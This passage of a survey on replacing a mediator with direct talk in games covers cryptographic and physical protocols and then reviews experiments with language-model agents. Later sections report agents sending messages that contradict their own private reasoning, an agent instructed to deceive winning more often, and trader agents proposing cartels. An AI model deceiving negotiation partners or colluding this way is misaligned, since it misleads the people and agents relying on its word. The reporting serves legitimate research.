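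Vida and Forges illustrate the problem with a game in which each player holds a bit. The secret is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and each player has to name it. If both are right, they get 3 each. If only one is right, that player gets 6 and the other loses 2. If both are wrong, they get nothing.

Each possible bit has a password with four possible values. A player knows only the password for the bit he holds, while the other player knows both passwords.

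A mediator can ask the players for their bits and passwords, and recommend actions at random if a password is wrong. A liar guesses the password correctly one time in four and gets 6. Otherwise he averages 7/4, so his overall average is about 2.81, less than the 3 he gets by being honest. In plain conversation, a wrong password also exposes a lie, but by then the liar may already have heard the other player's bit.

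With the dealer's help, the players can reproduce the mediator's plan. Suppose each round after the first has one chance in five of being the real one, and there are 100 possible check numbers. In a dummy round, a player who catches a cheat can hold his average payoff to 7/4 by naming 0 or 1 at random. Even if the cheat got 6 whenever the round was real or he guessed the check number, he would average at most

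$$0.99\,(0.2\times 6+0.8\times 1.75)+0.01\times 6\approx 2.63.$$

The players again do better by being honest. The talk lasts six rounds on average, including the first, but the players can't set a maximum number of rounds in advance, for the same reason as in the three-player secret-sharing game.

The scheme works for every communication equilibrium in which each type of each player gets strictly more than the payoff the other player could hold him to. An unlimited conversation would need an endless supply of signals, so the dealer can also hand out new ones in every round, without listening to the players. The punishments may not be credible, but the players can use credible ones if the plan also gives every type more than some equilibrium without communication does.

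### Envelopes and ballot boxes

Physical objects can also hide information. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, define an *envelope* as something that holds a value, keeps it hidden for a set time, and then reveals it unchanged. A *ballot box* also shuffles the envelopes.

The two drivers in Chicken could use envelopes and a ballot box. For each of the four entries in their list, they write one slip for each driver, and they check the slips together. They seal each slip in a small envelope marked with the driver's name, then seal each entry's two small envelopes in a large one. They shake the large envelopes in a ballot box and draw one. Each driver opens the small envelope with his name on it, and they burn the rest. They don't need a dealer or a cipher, but they must watch each other throughout.

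According to Vida and Forges, Ben-Porath showed in 1998 that two players without types can reach correlated equilibria if they can use urns or envelopes as well as talk. R. V. Krishna extended this approach to players with types in *Communication in games of incomplete information* (2007). Sergei Izmalkov, Matt Lepinski and Silvio Micali also extended it to players with types, and their version does more than reproduce a chosen equilibrium. As Abraham and colleagues describe it, if the players have a punishment, every equilibrium with the mediator corresponds to one without it, and vice versa, so the replacement adds no unwanted equilibria.

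Envelopes also remove the need for an open-ended conversation. In Vida and Forges's variation, the dealer gives each player the contents for, say, ten envelopes, only one of which will count. The players announce their types in code, seal their envelopes, and then exchange labels showing which envelope counts. They open the other nine from each player, check the contents, and finally open the two that count. To falsify only the envelope that counts, a player would have to guess which one it is before sealing it. This takes four rounds, whereas in the password game no fixed number of rounds is enough without envelopes.

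Ordinary channels can't do what a sealed envelope does. Encryption can hide a value and prevent the sender from changing it, but a sender who keeps the key can refuse to open the message, and a receiver who is given the key can open it early. An envelope on the table between them can't be opened early and doesn't need the sender's cooperation later. Abraham and colleagues report that standard assumptions about computers and networks are not enough to reproduce envelopes and ballot boxes.

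According to Dodis and Rabin's survey, two players with cryptography, secure channels and public announcements can compute a correct result and keep their inputs private, but one of them may learn the result and prevent the other from learning it. Envelopes make the computation *fair*, meaning that if one player learns the result, so does the other. With ballot boxes and public announcements as well, an honest player always learns the result, even if the other has unlimited computing power.

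The players have to trust that nobody can see through the envelopes or tamper with the box. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria*, by Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues, proposes a way to draw a correlated equilibrium using programs that run on a blockchain. Players who use these programs rely on the network that runs them.

### Types that a player can prove

Some private information can be at least partly verified. The passwords in Vida and Forges's game provide partial proof, because a liar has only a one in four chance of guessing correctly. Even with proof, when both players have something to reveal, they still face the problem of who reveals it first.

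When only one player is informed, proof can help the decision maker more than a mediator does. Suppose an adviser of type a has a certificate that type b can't forge. Type a shows it and gets x, his favourite action. The decision maker then knows that an adviser without a certificate is type b, so she plays z. She gets 3 every time, compared with an average of 2.5 with the mediator, but the adviser's average falls from 4/3 to 1.

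If type b had the certificate instead, he would keep it to himself, because the decision maker would then go on playing y, which gives him his highest payoff, 2. A certificate therefore helps her only if the type who has it wants her to know the truth. She also has to trust whoever issued it.

### Payments promised in advance

The players can also promise payments that depend on what turns out to be true. In the adviser game, the decision maker could promise to pay the adviser 2 if she plays z and his type turns out to be b. Playing z against type b then gives her 1 instead of 3, so she prefers y, which gives her 2.

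Type b can now tell the truth, since honesty gets him y, worth 2, while claiming to be type a gets him x, worth 1. Type a says "a" and gets x. The decision maker averages 2.5, as with the mediator, and the adviser gets 2 instead of 4/3. The decision maker never has to pay, because the promise stops her from choosing z.

In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, Geffner (2026) studies promises of this kind that are made before the sender learns anything. The promiser can commit to paying the other player or to giving up money altogether. An outsider must establish the truth afterwards and enforce the promise, but doesn't need to handle secrets before the decision.

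The total payoff depends on who promises first. If the receiver promises first, there is always an equilibrium with the highest total payoff that any decisions could produce. In the adviser game that total is 4.5, which the decision maker's promise achieves. But Geffner finds that the worst equilibrium can be worse than every equilibrium of the original game.

If the sender promises first, the total never falls below what the players would get from the best single action chosen without any information, which is 3 in the adviser game. But the players may be unable to achieve the highest total. If both promise at the same time, the total can be lower than in any equilibrium without payments, because each chooses promises for their own benefit.

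### When an informed player chooses the mediator

A player's choice of mediator can reveal his private information. *Informed communication equilibrium* (Koessler and Skreta, 2026) considers a player who knows his type when he chooses the mediator. The other players can communicate only through the mediator he chooses. A platform that sets the rules for its users may be in this player's position.

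In the adviser game, type b does worse with the mediator than with no talk, so if he could choose, he might propose having no mediator. But she could take this as a sign that he is type b and play z, which gives him nothing. If he expects this, he proposes the mediator, and so does type a.

Koessler and Skreta prove that a communication equilibrium survives this kind of choice exactly when, for some belief about the informed player, there is an equilibrium without communication in which each of his types gets no more than in the communication equilibrium. In the adviser game, every communication equilibrium meets this condition, because z is the worst action for both types and the decision maker will play it if she is sure that she faces type b.

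In other games, a plan can fail because the belief that deters one type from staying silent makes silence attractive to another. Koessler and Skreta give an example with several receivers where this rules out the plan the informed player would have chosen before learning his type.

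## What learned agents say and believe when talk is free

People reveal more than equilibrium theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, had laboratory participants play Crawford and Sobel's game, in which a biased expert advises a decision maker. As in the theory, experts revealed less when their interests differed more from the decision maker's, and average payoffs were very close to those of the most informative equilibrium. But the experts' messages consistently revealed more than that equilibrium allows. *Cheap Talk Games* found the same with Taiwanese participants and classified them by how many steps of strategic reasoning they seemed to take. In such classifications, the most naive expert tells the truth, and the next exaggerates by exactly his bias, which would get him the decision he wants from a decision maker who believed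 him. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two experts advise the same decision maker and found that the experts exaggerated more over time until communication broke down.

Researchers have since run similar experiments with computer programs that learn how to behave instead of following rules written for the game. Some learn by playing, and others are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then respond to written instructions. The experiments bear on whether the agents' messages are informative, whether talk helps them coordinate, and whether they reach the outcomes a mediator could achieve. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, because an adviser can be informative when there is nothing to coordinate, and two agents with nothing to reveal can still coordinate by talking.

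A reinforcement learner tries different actions and gradually repeats those that earn the most reward, so it can learn what to say without knowing any game theory. *Cheap talking algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024) simulates such learners in the Crawford–Sobel game. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these learners' messages tended to become less informative as the sender's bias grew. The theory predicts this, and people behave the same way. But it doesn't show that the learners reached an equilibrium, because messages can become less informative as bias grows and still reveal more or less than they would in equilibrium.

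### Advisers that add their bias

Language models carry over habits from their training when they play a game they have never practised. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used eight models as senders, from the older GPT-4o to newer "reasoning" models such as GPT-5.5, which work through a problem before answering. They gave each model its bias, the payoff rule and a number between 0 and 1, and the model wrote a short message to a receiver.

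Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored how informative the messages were, from 0 if they reveal nothing to 1 if they always reveal which of 20 equal intervals the number lies in. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which did not follow the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Score in that equilibrium | Models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
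| **0** | Full revelation | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| **0.01** | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| **0.04** | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| **0.08** | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| **0.12** | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The scores fall as the bias grows but stay far above the equilibrium level, and at the largest bias they are 4.5 times that level. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or telling them to be honest, makes almost no difference.

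The models typically stated the true number plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A sender would do this if it expected the receiver to believe the report, like the expert in the human studies who exaggerates by exactly his bias. But anyone who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number.

If the bias is 0.12 and the true number is 0.50, the model writes 0.62. The receiver was a statistical program, not another agent. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted it to the messages and the true numbers, so it learns to subtract 0.12 and picks 0.50. The sender's ideal pick is 0.62, so it loses 0.12² = 0.0144.

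This is not an equilibrium, because if the receiver always subtracted 0.12, the sender would do better to write 0.74 and get the 0.62 it wanted. In the experiment, however, no sender could gain from this for long. The researchers fitted the program after the models had written their messages, so it would have learned to subtract more. The sender's loss would also have been higher in the equilibrium. At this bias, the sender says only whether the number is above or below 0.26, and its average loss is 0.0496. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that telling the truth served the sender better here, so their results don't show what the models would do where being vague is the better choice.

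The models might also have revealed so much because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by telling the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80%. The other two reasoning models did so in 20 to 64%, and the four models without reasoning almost never named one.

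Some of this may reflect the models following instructions. When the researchers gave them a number of intervals that was two too high, so that no equilibrium existed, Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of its messages, while every other model did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been producing however many intervals the instructions mentioned. The formula for the intervals is also standard, so the models may have recalled it from training data. Without a hint, none of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium, even though they correctly said what each side wanted in 41 of 45 test questions.

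How much a message conveys also depends on how the receiver reads it. The study's original program took the first number in each message, so it read "Interval 7" as the number 7. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages after the hint, but the program scored them only 0.170. A corrected program scored them 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the error only by reading the messages themselves.

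### Steadier play in repeated games

In other experiments, the agents have no private types and use messages to say what they intend to do. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The experiments used four small language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The instructions presented the game in six ways, for example as a business or an international relations problem.

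In half of the games, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each round. Lorè and Heydari calculated the share of agents that cooperated in each round and how far these shares deviated from a smooth curve. Messages significantly reduced this deviation in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and presentation, and significantly increased it in none. For Qwen 2.5 7B with a neutral presentation, the deviation fell from 0.374 to 0.058.

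Language models usually pick each word partly at random. When Lorè and Heydari turned this randomness off, messages made play smoother in 11 combinations, left it unchanged in 11 and made it less smooth in two. In both combinations where play became less smooth, the instructions presented the game as a social situation. Lorè and Heydari suggest that friendly language conflicted with payoffs that reward defection.

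In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) extended the experiment to 19,200 pairs of agents and four games, using the same models. They counted how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. On average, agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, and increased it in five.

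In the table, the payoffs and the reductions in switching come from Lorè and colleagues. The last column follows from the payoffs.

| Game | Both play A | A against B | B against A | Both play B | Reduction in switching (percentage points) | Highest equal payoff with a mediator, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 45.8 | 1 |
| **Snowdrift** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 51.6 | 3 |
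| **Stag Hunt** | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 38.7 | 5 |
| **Harmony** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 43.5 | 5 |

Much of the improvement came from agents switching actions less often. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents changed their action after every round, even in Harmony, where A always gives a higher payoff than B. Lorè and colleagues note that these models may simply tend not to repeat the last action in their instructions, and that testing this would require showing them the history in other ways. Gemma and Falcon switched less to begin with, and messages reduced their switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 points.

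Talk also helped the agents coordinate better, in the sense that they both played A more often and earned more. Depending on the game, the share of rounds in which both played A rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, and each agent's average payoff rose by 0.40 to 1.04 per round.

However, these games can't show whether talk is as good as a mediator, because two ideal players wouldn't need a mediator to reach the highest equal payoff in a single round. In Stag Hunt and Harmony, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose A, and doing so gives them the highest payoffs. Snowdrift has the same structure as Chicken, and the players can use a jointly controlled lottery to decide who plays B, for an average of 3 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a mediator couldn't persuade anyone to play A in a single round. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player can punish a defection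 later, and the researchers didn't tell the agents when the game would end. But players can threaten to punish defection without a mediator.

### The content of a message and its mere presence

A message might help because of its content, or because any extra text changes how the model responds. To separate these effects, Lorè and colleagues replaced only the latest message before each decision in recorded games. They then calculated the model's expected switching rate from its probabilities for A and B. Positive numbers below are percentage-point reductions in switching compared with no message.

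| Latest message | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The partner's real message** | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| **The agent's own message, labelled as the partner's** | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Unrelated text** | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| **Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's message** | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Message content clearly affects Qwen. A real message reduces switching much more than unrelated text does, and unrelated text increases switching when it is labeled as the partner's. But Qwen responds just as strongly to its own message when it is labeled as the partner's, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on learning something that only the partner could have said.

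Unrelated text has about the same effect on Falcon as a real message. The latest real message has almost no immediate effect on Gemma or Granite, yet messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points over whole games. Lorè and colleagues suggest that this larger effect may come from earlier messages, the agent's own messages, or how play develops over several rounds.

The agents also responded differently to the same message depending on what the partner had just done. Lorè and colleagues gave them standard messages that stressed either mutual benefit or self-interest. Gemma's expected switching was 11.9 points higher after the self-interested message than after the cooperative one if the partner had just played A, but 24.3 points lower if the partner had just played B. The partner's last action affected the responses of all four models, so they were not reacting only to the tone of the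 message.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Lorè and colleagues also measured how the internal activity of two of the models differed after cooperative and self-interested messages, then removed this difference each time the model chose an action. Removing it in one late layer of Qwen raised switching from 6% to 70%. They didn't compare this with removing a random part of the activity, so the result shows that the removed component matters, but not that messages have their effect only through it.

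Very short messages can make agents play less steadily. Lorè and Heydari placed 50 agents in networks where each sent one message to all its neighbours. When they limited messages to one word, Qwen and Gemma played less steadily in random networks than with no messages at all, though Falcon played more steadily. The same limit had made little difference when agents played in pairs.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

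Agents may talk about working together without doing it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, studied two traders who both know the true value of an asset and choose how much of it to order. Larger orders earn more until they move the price too far, and each trader's orders worsen the price for the other. In the competitive equilibrium, each trader orders 0.71 units for every unit of value. In a cartel, each would order 0.53 and earn an eighth more profit.

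Tran and Yu let each trader send a message of up to 30 words in every period, which the other trader saw in the next. With traders based on the small model Qwen3-8B, 84% of the assessed messages proposed acting together when the traders could see each other's past orders, and 79% did when they saw only the total. These figures leave out messages saying that the asset was worth zero, when there is no reason to trade. A cartel requires its members to trade less, but more than half of the messages proposed trading more and at most 24% proposed trading less.

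The traders' average orders were about 1.9 units per unit of value in the first case and 1.6 in the second, more than twice the competitive level. If both traders order this much, they push the price past the asset's value and lose money. Tran and Yu don't report results for traders without messages alongside these, so these results don't show whether talk made the trading more or less aggressive.

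None of the Qwen messages threatened to punish a trader who broke an agreement. To see whether the traders would punish one anyway, Tran and Yu copied the market while it was running and forced one trader in the copy to change its order for one period. The copy used the same random draws as the original, so any difference in the other trader's behaviour was a response to the forced change. The other trader did not measurably respond in either case. A cartel can't last among self-interested traders under these conditions, because a trader loses nothing by breaking it.

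Agents based on another model, Mistral-7B, proposed acting together in only 16% of their messages. A few of those messages set conditions, but most of these were taunts or statements that the trader would do the opposite of its rival. Tran and Yu found no message that threatened a rival for trading more than agreed.

An agent's private notes can be equally misleading. In a pricing game without messages between the firms, agents based on openly available models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and fully matched a rival's price cut. This difference in behavior became clear only when Tran and Yu forced one firm to cut its price.

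### Secret objectives and temporary allies

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a strategy game of the same name in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective, to control two particular regions, and the first to complete theirs wins. Players see only the part of the map near their own territories. They can negotiate in private, and their promises have real consequences, but nothing binds them to keep those promises.

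The agents, which ran on six models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, won 22.2% of games on average. When O'Neill and colleagues barred one agent from negotiating, its win rate fell to 12.3%. When they told it to deal with only one opponent, it won 16.7% of games, but this drop could have been due to chance.

A player therefore benefits from being able to talk when its rivals can. That doesn't mean talk makes the group better off, because only one player can win and any gain comes at the others' expense. Such a conflict would make talk worthless between two players, but in a group of four, two can help each other at the expense of the rest, so they may have reason to exchange some truthful information.

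The agents were often unreliable. O'Neill and colleagues classified a message as deceptive if it conflicted with the sender's private written reasoning, and found at least one such message in 20.2% of the agents' negotiations. This measure is valid only if the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model made its choices, and Tran and Yu point out that it may not. O'Neill and colleagues also checked promises against later actions. The agents kept 70.2% of their agreements and human players kept 65.4%, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, clearly more than the humans.

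The agents were also more accommodating than humans. They reached a deal in 94% of negotiations, significantly more often than humans did. When they made a deal, they were about six times as likely as humans to promise to send troops to help an opponent.

This made them easy to exploit. When O'Neill and colleagues told one agent to deceive others when necessary, the share of its negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21% to 83%, and it kept fewer of its promises. Its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. In equilibrium, players would expect others to lie when lying helps them, and would discount what they hear. But enough of this agent's opponents still acted on its messages for deception to help it win. The experiment changed only one player's instructions, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would last if everyone deceived, or if the other agents could learn from many games.

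### No direct comparison with a mediator

None of these studies tests whether learned agents with private types can achieve by talking what a mediator could. O'Neill and colleagues give their players secret objectives but don't calculate a mediator's best plan. The traders in Tran and Yu's market all have the same information about the asset, and the agents in the repeated games have no types. The sender in the Crawford–Sobel experiment has a type, but Hasani Balyani and colleagues compare its messages with the best equilibrium of a single round of talk.

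The formula from the section on how much is lost without a mediator applies to that game. When the bias is 0.12, no mediator can bring the receiver's average squared error below 0.12 × 0.88 / 3 = 0.0352. The language models' median loss as senders was 0.0163. Of this, 0.0144 came from the bias, which leaves about 0.002 for the receiver's error, far less than with any mediator.

A high payoff doesn't mean that the models had replaced the mediator. The mediator's limit applies to senders who lie whenever lying benefits them, but these models revealed almost everything to a receiver that had already adapted to them. The payoff may only show that the agents missed opportunities to deceive each other.

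In Myerson's adviser game, a language model that reported honestly half the time and sent uninformative messages otherwise could give the decision maker the same average payoff as the mediator, if she could tell which messages were honest. So to show that the agents had implemented the mediator's plan, an experiment would have to check not just the average payoff but also how often each type's report led to each action, and whether either agent could gain by lying or by ignoring what it heard.

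## Which assumptions learned agents break

The theorems about replacing a mediator allow for players who can lie, whether firms or language models, and don't assume that anyone can check their messages. Players tell the truth when the plan makes lying unprofitable. Learned agents may break the other assumptions: that the designer knows what the players want, that only a few of them deviate together, that their channels and random draws are secret, and that they carry out the protocol exactly.

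### Known payoffs and known odds

The inequalities that define a communication equilibrium contain the players' payoffs and type probabilities. A designer who gets either wrong may choose a plan that fails even with a mediator. In Myerson's adviser game, the decision maker obeys a recommendation of y because she initially thinks the two types are equally likely. If she initially thought type a had a probability of only 0.4, she would assign probability 3/4 to type b after hearing y. She would then disobey, because she would expect 2.25 from z and 2 from y.

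Economists can often assume that a firm wants profit. A developer chooses a learned agent's training data and rewards, but these don't guarantee what the agent will pursue in a new situation, and the developer may be unable to tell. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues, a learned agent with unclear aims therefore belongs with the $t$ players, not the $k$ players, even if it is perfectly rational.

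Not knowing what learned agents want can make the mediator much harder to replace. Suppose three agents might deviate. If the designer knows what they want, the thresholds from the section on coalitions require a group of at least seven with a punishment, or four with cryptography. If the designer doesn't know, both numbers rise to ten, and the plan must also protect the honest players from anything the three might do, which many plans can't. If nobody knows what any of the agents want, $t$ is the size of the whole group and no threshold can be met.

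Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson's protocol is the least affected because it works whatever the payoffs are, but the designer still needs to know the payoffs to choose a plan worth carrying out.

### Copies of one model

Most of the protocols allow for only one deviator at a time. Copies of the same model may deviate together, even without communicating, because if one copy concludes that it would gain by breaking the protocol, others with similar instructions will probably conclude the same. They can also pool their information over the private channels that the protocol gives every pair.

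Suppose six of ten agents run on one model. Treating the six as a coalition gives these minimum group sizes:

| What the agents need besides private channels | Six copies with known aims | Six copies with unknown aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 19 | 19 |
| **A punishment and known payoffs** | 13 | 19 |
| **Public announcements** | 13 | 13 |
| **Cryptography** | 7 | 19 |
| **Cryptography and a directory of keys** | 7 | 7 |

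Ten agents can therefore only approximate the mediator, and they need cryptography to do it. If the copies' aims are unknown, the agents also need a trusted directory of keys. Without cryptography, ten agents can tolerate three copies, or four if they have a punishment or public announcements.

This inference from the theorems assumes the worst case. Copies that work for rival firms have different instructions and private data, so one copy may have no reason to help another. But copies can also make the same mistake without coordinating. In Gerardi's majority protocol, for example, the receiver accepts a mistake if two of the three senders run on the same model and both make it.

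### Private channels and secret draws

Secret sharing and the permutation schemes both require channels that nobody else can read and random numbers that nobody else can guess. Agents' messages usually pass through software that an operator or platform can log. The recipient may also be unsure who sent a message. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for AI agents, reports that two common standards, MCP (which connects models to tools and data) and A2A (which connects agents to each other), have gaps in how they establish where messages come from. It describes these gaps as especially important when agents delegate work to other organisations.

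A language model may also be a poor source of secret numbers. Users can turn off the randomness in its choice of words, as Lorè and Heydari did in some of their experiments. Two copies with the same instructions would then probably name the same "random" number. In the earlier secret-sharing example, firm 1 hid its cost of 3 with a slope of 4, and firm 3 received the share 4. If firm 3's agent guessed the slope, it could work out the cost from that single share by subtracting 3 × 4 to get −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Anyone who can read the model's written reasoning may be able to find the slope there without guessing.

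### Long protocols and costly effort

Forges's mechanism needed lists of 12,960 entries for the small adviser game. The theorems assume that players handle such lists effortlessly and without error.

Halpern and Pass show that an equilibrium may not exist if computation reduces a player's payoff. Their example is rock-paper-scissors. Every move has the same average payoff against an opponent who chooses at random, so a player whose payoff is reduced by randomising would rather play rock every time. But then the opponent would always play paper, and the first player would want to switch to scissors, so no pair of strategies is stable.

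By the same reasoning, a jointly controlled lottery could fail. If one agent's number is random, so is the sum, and the second agent has no reason to spend effort randomizing its own. But if that second agent announces the same number every time, its partner can choose the outcome.

Halpern and Pass also find that the revelation principle can fail when using more computation lowers a player's payoff. The communication equilibrium inequalities may then not describe every outcome that players can achieve by communicating.

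### When a partner breaks its word

Equilibrium also requires players to respond sensibly to what others do. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested this with groups of four agents playing five rounds of Stag Hunt. In each round, every agent sent one word to the others and then chose to hunt stag or hare. Agents that hunted stag got 10 each if all four did so and nothing otherwise, while an agent that hunted hare always got 3.

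In the main experiment, the agents ran on four open models from 2024: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. El Mir and colleagues replaced one or two agents with a script that always said "stag" and hunted hare. Another version of the script said "stag" but hunted hare only half the time. The researchers ran 20 games under each condition.

| Scripted agents | Rounds in which all four hunted stag | How often the other agents chose stag | Other agents' average payoff per round |
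|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 77% | 89% | 8.0 |
| **One** | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| **One, hunting hare half the time** | 12% | 61% | 2.4 |
| **Two** | 0% | 43% | 1.7 |

The zeros follow from the rules, since four agents can't all hunt stag if one always hunts hare. Even a mediator who told everyone to hunt stag couldn't have prevented this. The plan is not 1-immune, in the terms used for coalitions.

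With one scripted agent, 98% of the other agents hunted stag in the first round. After they had seen the betrayal, 43% did so in the second round, and 38% still did in the last. Against a partner that always hunts hare, hunting hare would have earned them 3 instead of nothing.

The models responded differently to the first betrayal. Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted hare for the rest of every game, while Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42 per round, and Qwen and Llama averaged 0.45. All four were instructed that their sole objective was to maximise their own score. A designer who assumed that this instruction described their payoffs would have predicted the behaviour of two of the models badly.

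A model's behaviour could also change with the group. In two other groups of four, GPT-4o hunted hare for the rest of the game after a betrayal in all 27 games, but in 12 of them it had hunted hare from the first round, before any betrayal. In groups of five and six, it switched permanently to hare in only 10 of 27 games.

El Mir and colleagues also limited who could see whose messages, without any scripted agents. In a ring, each agent saw the messages of its two neighbours. In a star, one agent saw every message and the others saw only that agent's. The table shows how often all four hunted stag:

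| Network | Agents told who could see what | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone sees everything** | 70% | 100% |
| **Ring** | 5% | 100% |
| **Star** | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because the agents knew that messages were hidden, not because they lacked the information. But the instructions also differed in other ways. Only the agents told about the network were asked "Is it safe to cooperate?" and told how many players there were. Without that number, an agent in the ring might not have known that a fourth player existed. The wording may explain much of the effect, since telling agents about the network coincided with less cooperation even when nothing was hidden.

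Protocols that replace a mediator with direct talk hide most messages from most players, and the players know it. If a mention of hidden messages can make a model abandon a plan that benefits everyone, it might also make the model abandon a protocol that is in the model's own interest.

El Mir and colleagues also put a scripted deceiver in the star. Agents in a star without one had chosen stag 24% of the time. The other agents chose it 13% of the time when the deceiver was at the centre and 28% when it was elsewhere, so the deceiver seems to have made them choose stag less often only when it was at the centre.

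The agents also made slips in 29 of 12,600 decisions, stating one choice in their written reasoning and giving the other as their answer. If errors were independent, a model with this error rate would complete a 1,000-step protocol without an error only about one time in ten.

### Letting ordinary software run the protocol

A model doesn't have to carry out the protocol itself. It could give its type to an ordinary program, which would exchange messages with the other agents' programs and return a recommendation. The model would then choose an action. This would restore some of the assumptions:

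| Assumption | With software running the protocol |
|---|---|
| **Exact play** | Restored for the protocol, and random numbers cost almost nothing |
| **Secret draws** | Restored if neither the models nor their operators can see them |
| **Private channels** | Encryption hides the messages and signatures identify the senders, but the agents need keys they can trust |
| **Separate deviations** | Still open, because copies can all report false types or disobey |
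| **Known payoffs and odds** | Still open |
| **Keeping to the equilibrium** | Still open for the reported type and the final action |

All the thresholds still apply if each agent's owner can rewrite its program, because the owner can make it send false messages. If the agents can verify that everyone is running the same unaltered program, they can cheat only by reporting a false type or disobeying the recommendation, and the communication equilibrium inequalities already make both unprofitable.

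Secure hardware offers one way to verify this. It prevents outside software from reading or altering a running program, and it signs a fingerprint of the program's code so that others can check which program is running (Duddu and He, 2026, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*).

Developers have built parts of such a system. In *AgentCrypt* (2025), an agent always encrypts the information it retrieves before sending it, so a recipient without the right key can't read it, even if the sender retrieved the wrong information. A study in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) uses secure multiparty computation to let software agents negotiate over several linked issues without revealing their preferences. An earlier protocol handled only two agents, and the study shows that private negotiation is also feasible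 with more. Both protect private information, but neither ensures that an agent enters its true preferences.

### Disclosing on condition that others do

If agents can prove their types, they no longer need an incentive to report them honestly. But an agent may refuse to show its proof if others could use the information against it.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with the example of two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory but doesn't know how strong country 2's army is. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but it keeps them out because they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

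Country 2 could safely admit the inspectors if country 1 first committed not to attack the weak point and to make an offer that reflected the inspectors' findings. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this by having each player submit a commitment device, a rule that determines what the player discloses and does based on the other players' devices. If all the devices match the agreed ones, the players reveal their types to each other and carry out the plan. If one player submits a different device, the others share their types only among themselves and punish that player.

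The players can provably reach any feasible payoffs that give each type at least the payoff the others could hold it to. In the adviser game, this lets the decision maker learn the adviser's type every time, which she couldn't do with a mediator. Type b can't avoid z by withholding his type, because the decision maker's device would also play z if he did.

A device that cooperates only with exact matches would reject a partner whose code differed trivially. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe programs that simulate each other to check whether the others would disclose and cooperate. To avoid simulating each other forever, the programs cooperate without checking with a small probability $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game by deviating.

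Inspecting a learned agent's code could show what it will do, even if its aims are unclear. But the punishments still depend on the agents' payoffs. The theorem also covers only one deviator at a time, so copies of one model could still defeat the plan by deviating together.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current AI systems can't make such commitments. An agent would have to show that the code it shares really controls its behaviour, and sharing the code might reveal its type. Agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments, which may be implicit in a neural network's parameters. One suggestion is to put copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other and report only what the agents have agreed to disclose. Because the box makes no strategic decisions, DiGiovanni and Clifton don't consider it a mediator, but the agents would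 still have to trust it.

### The case for using a mediator

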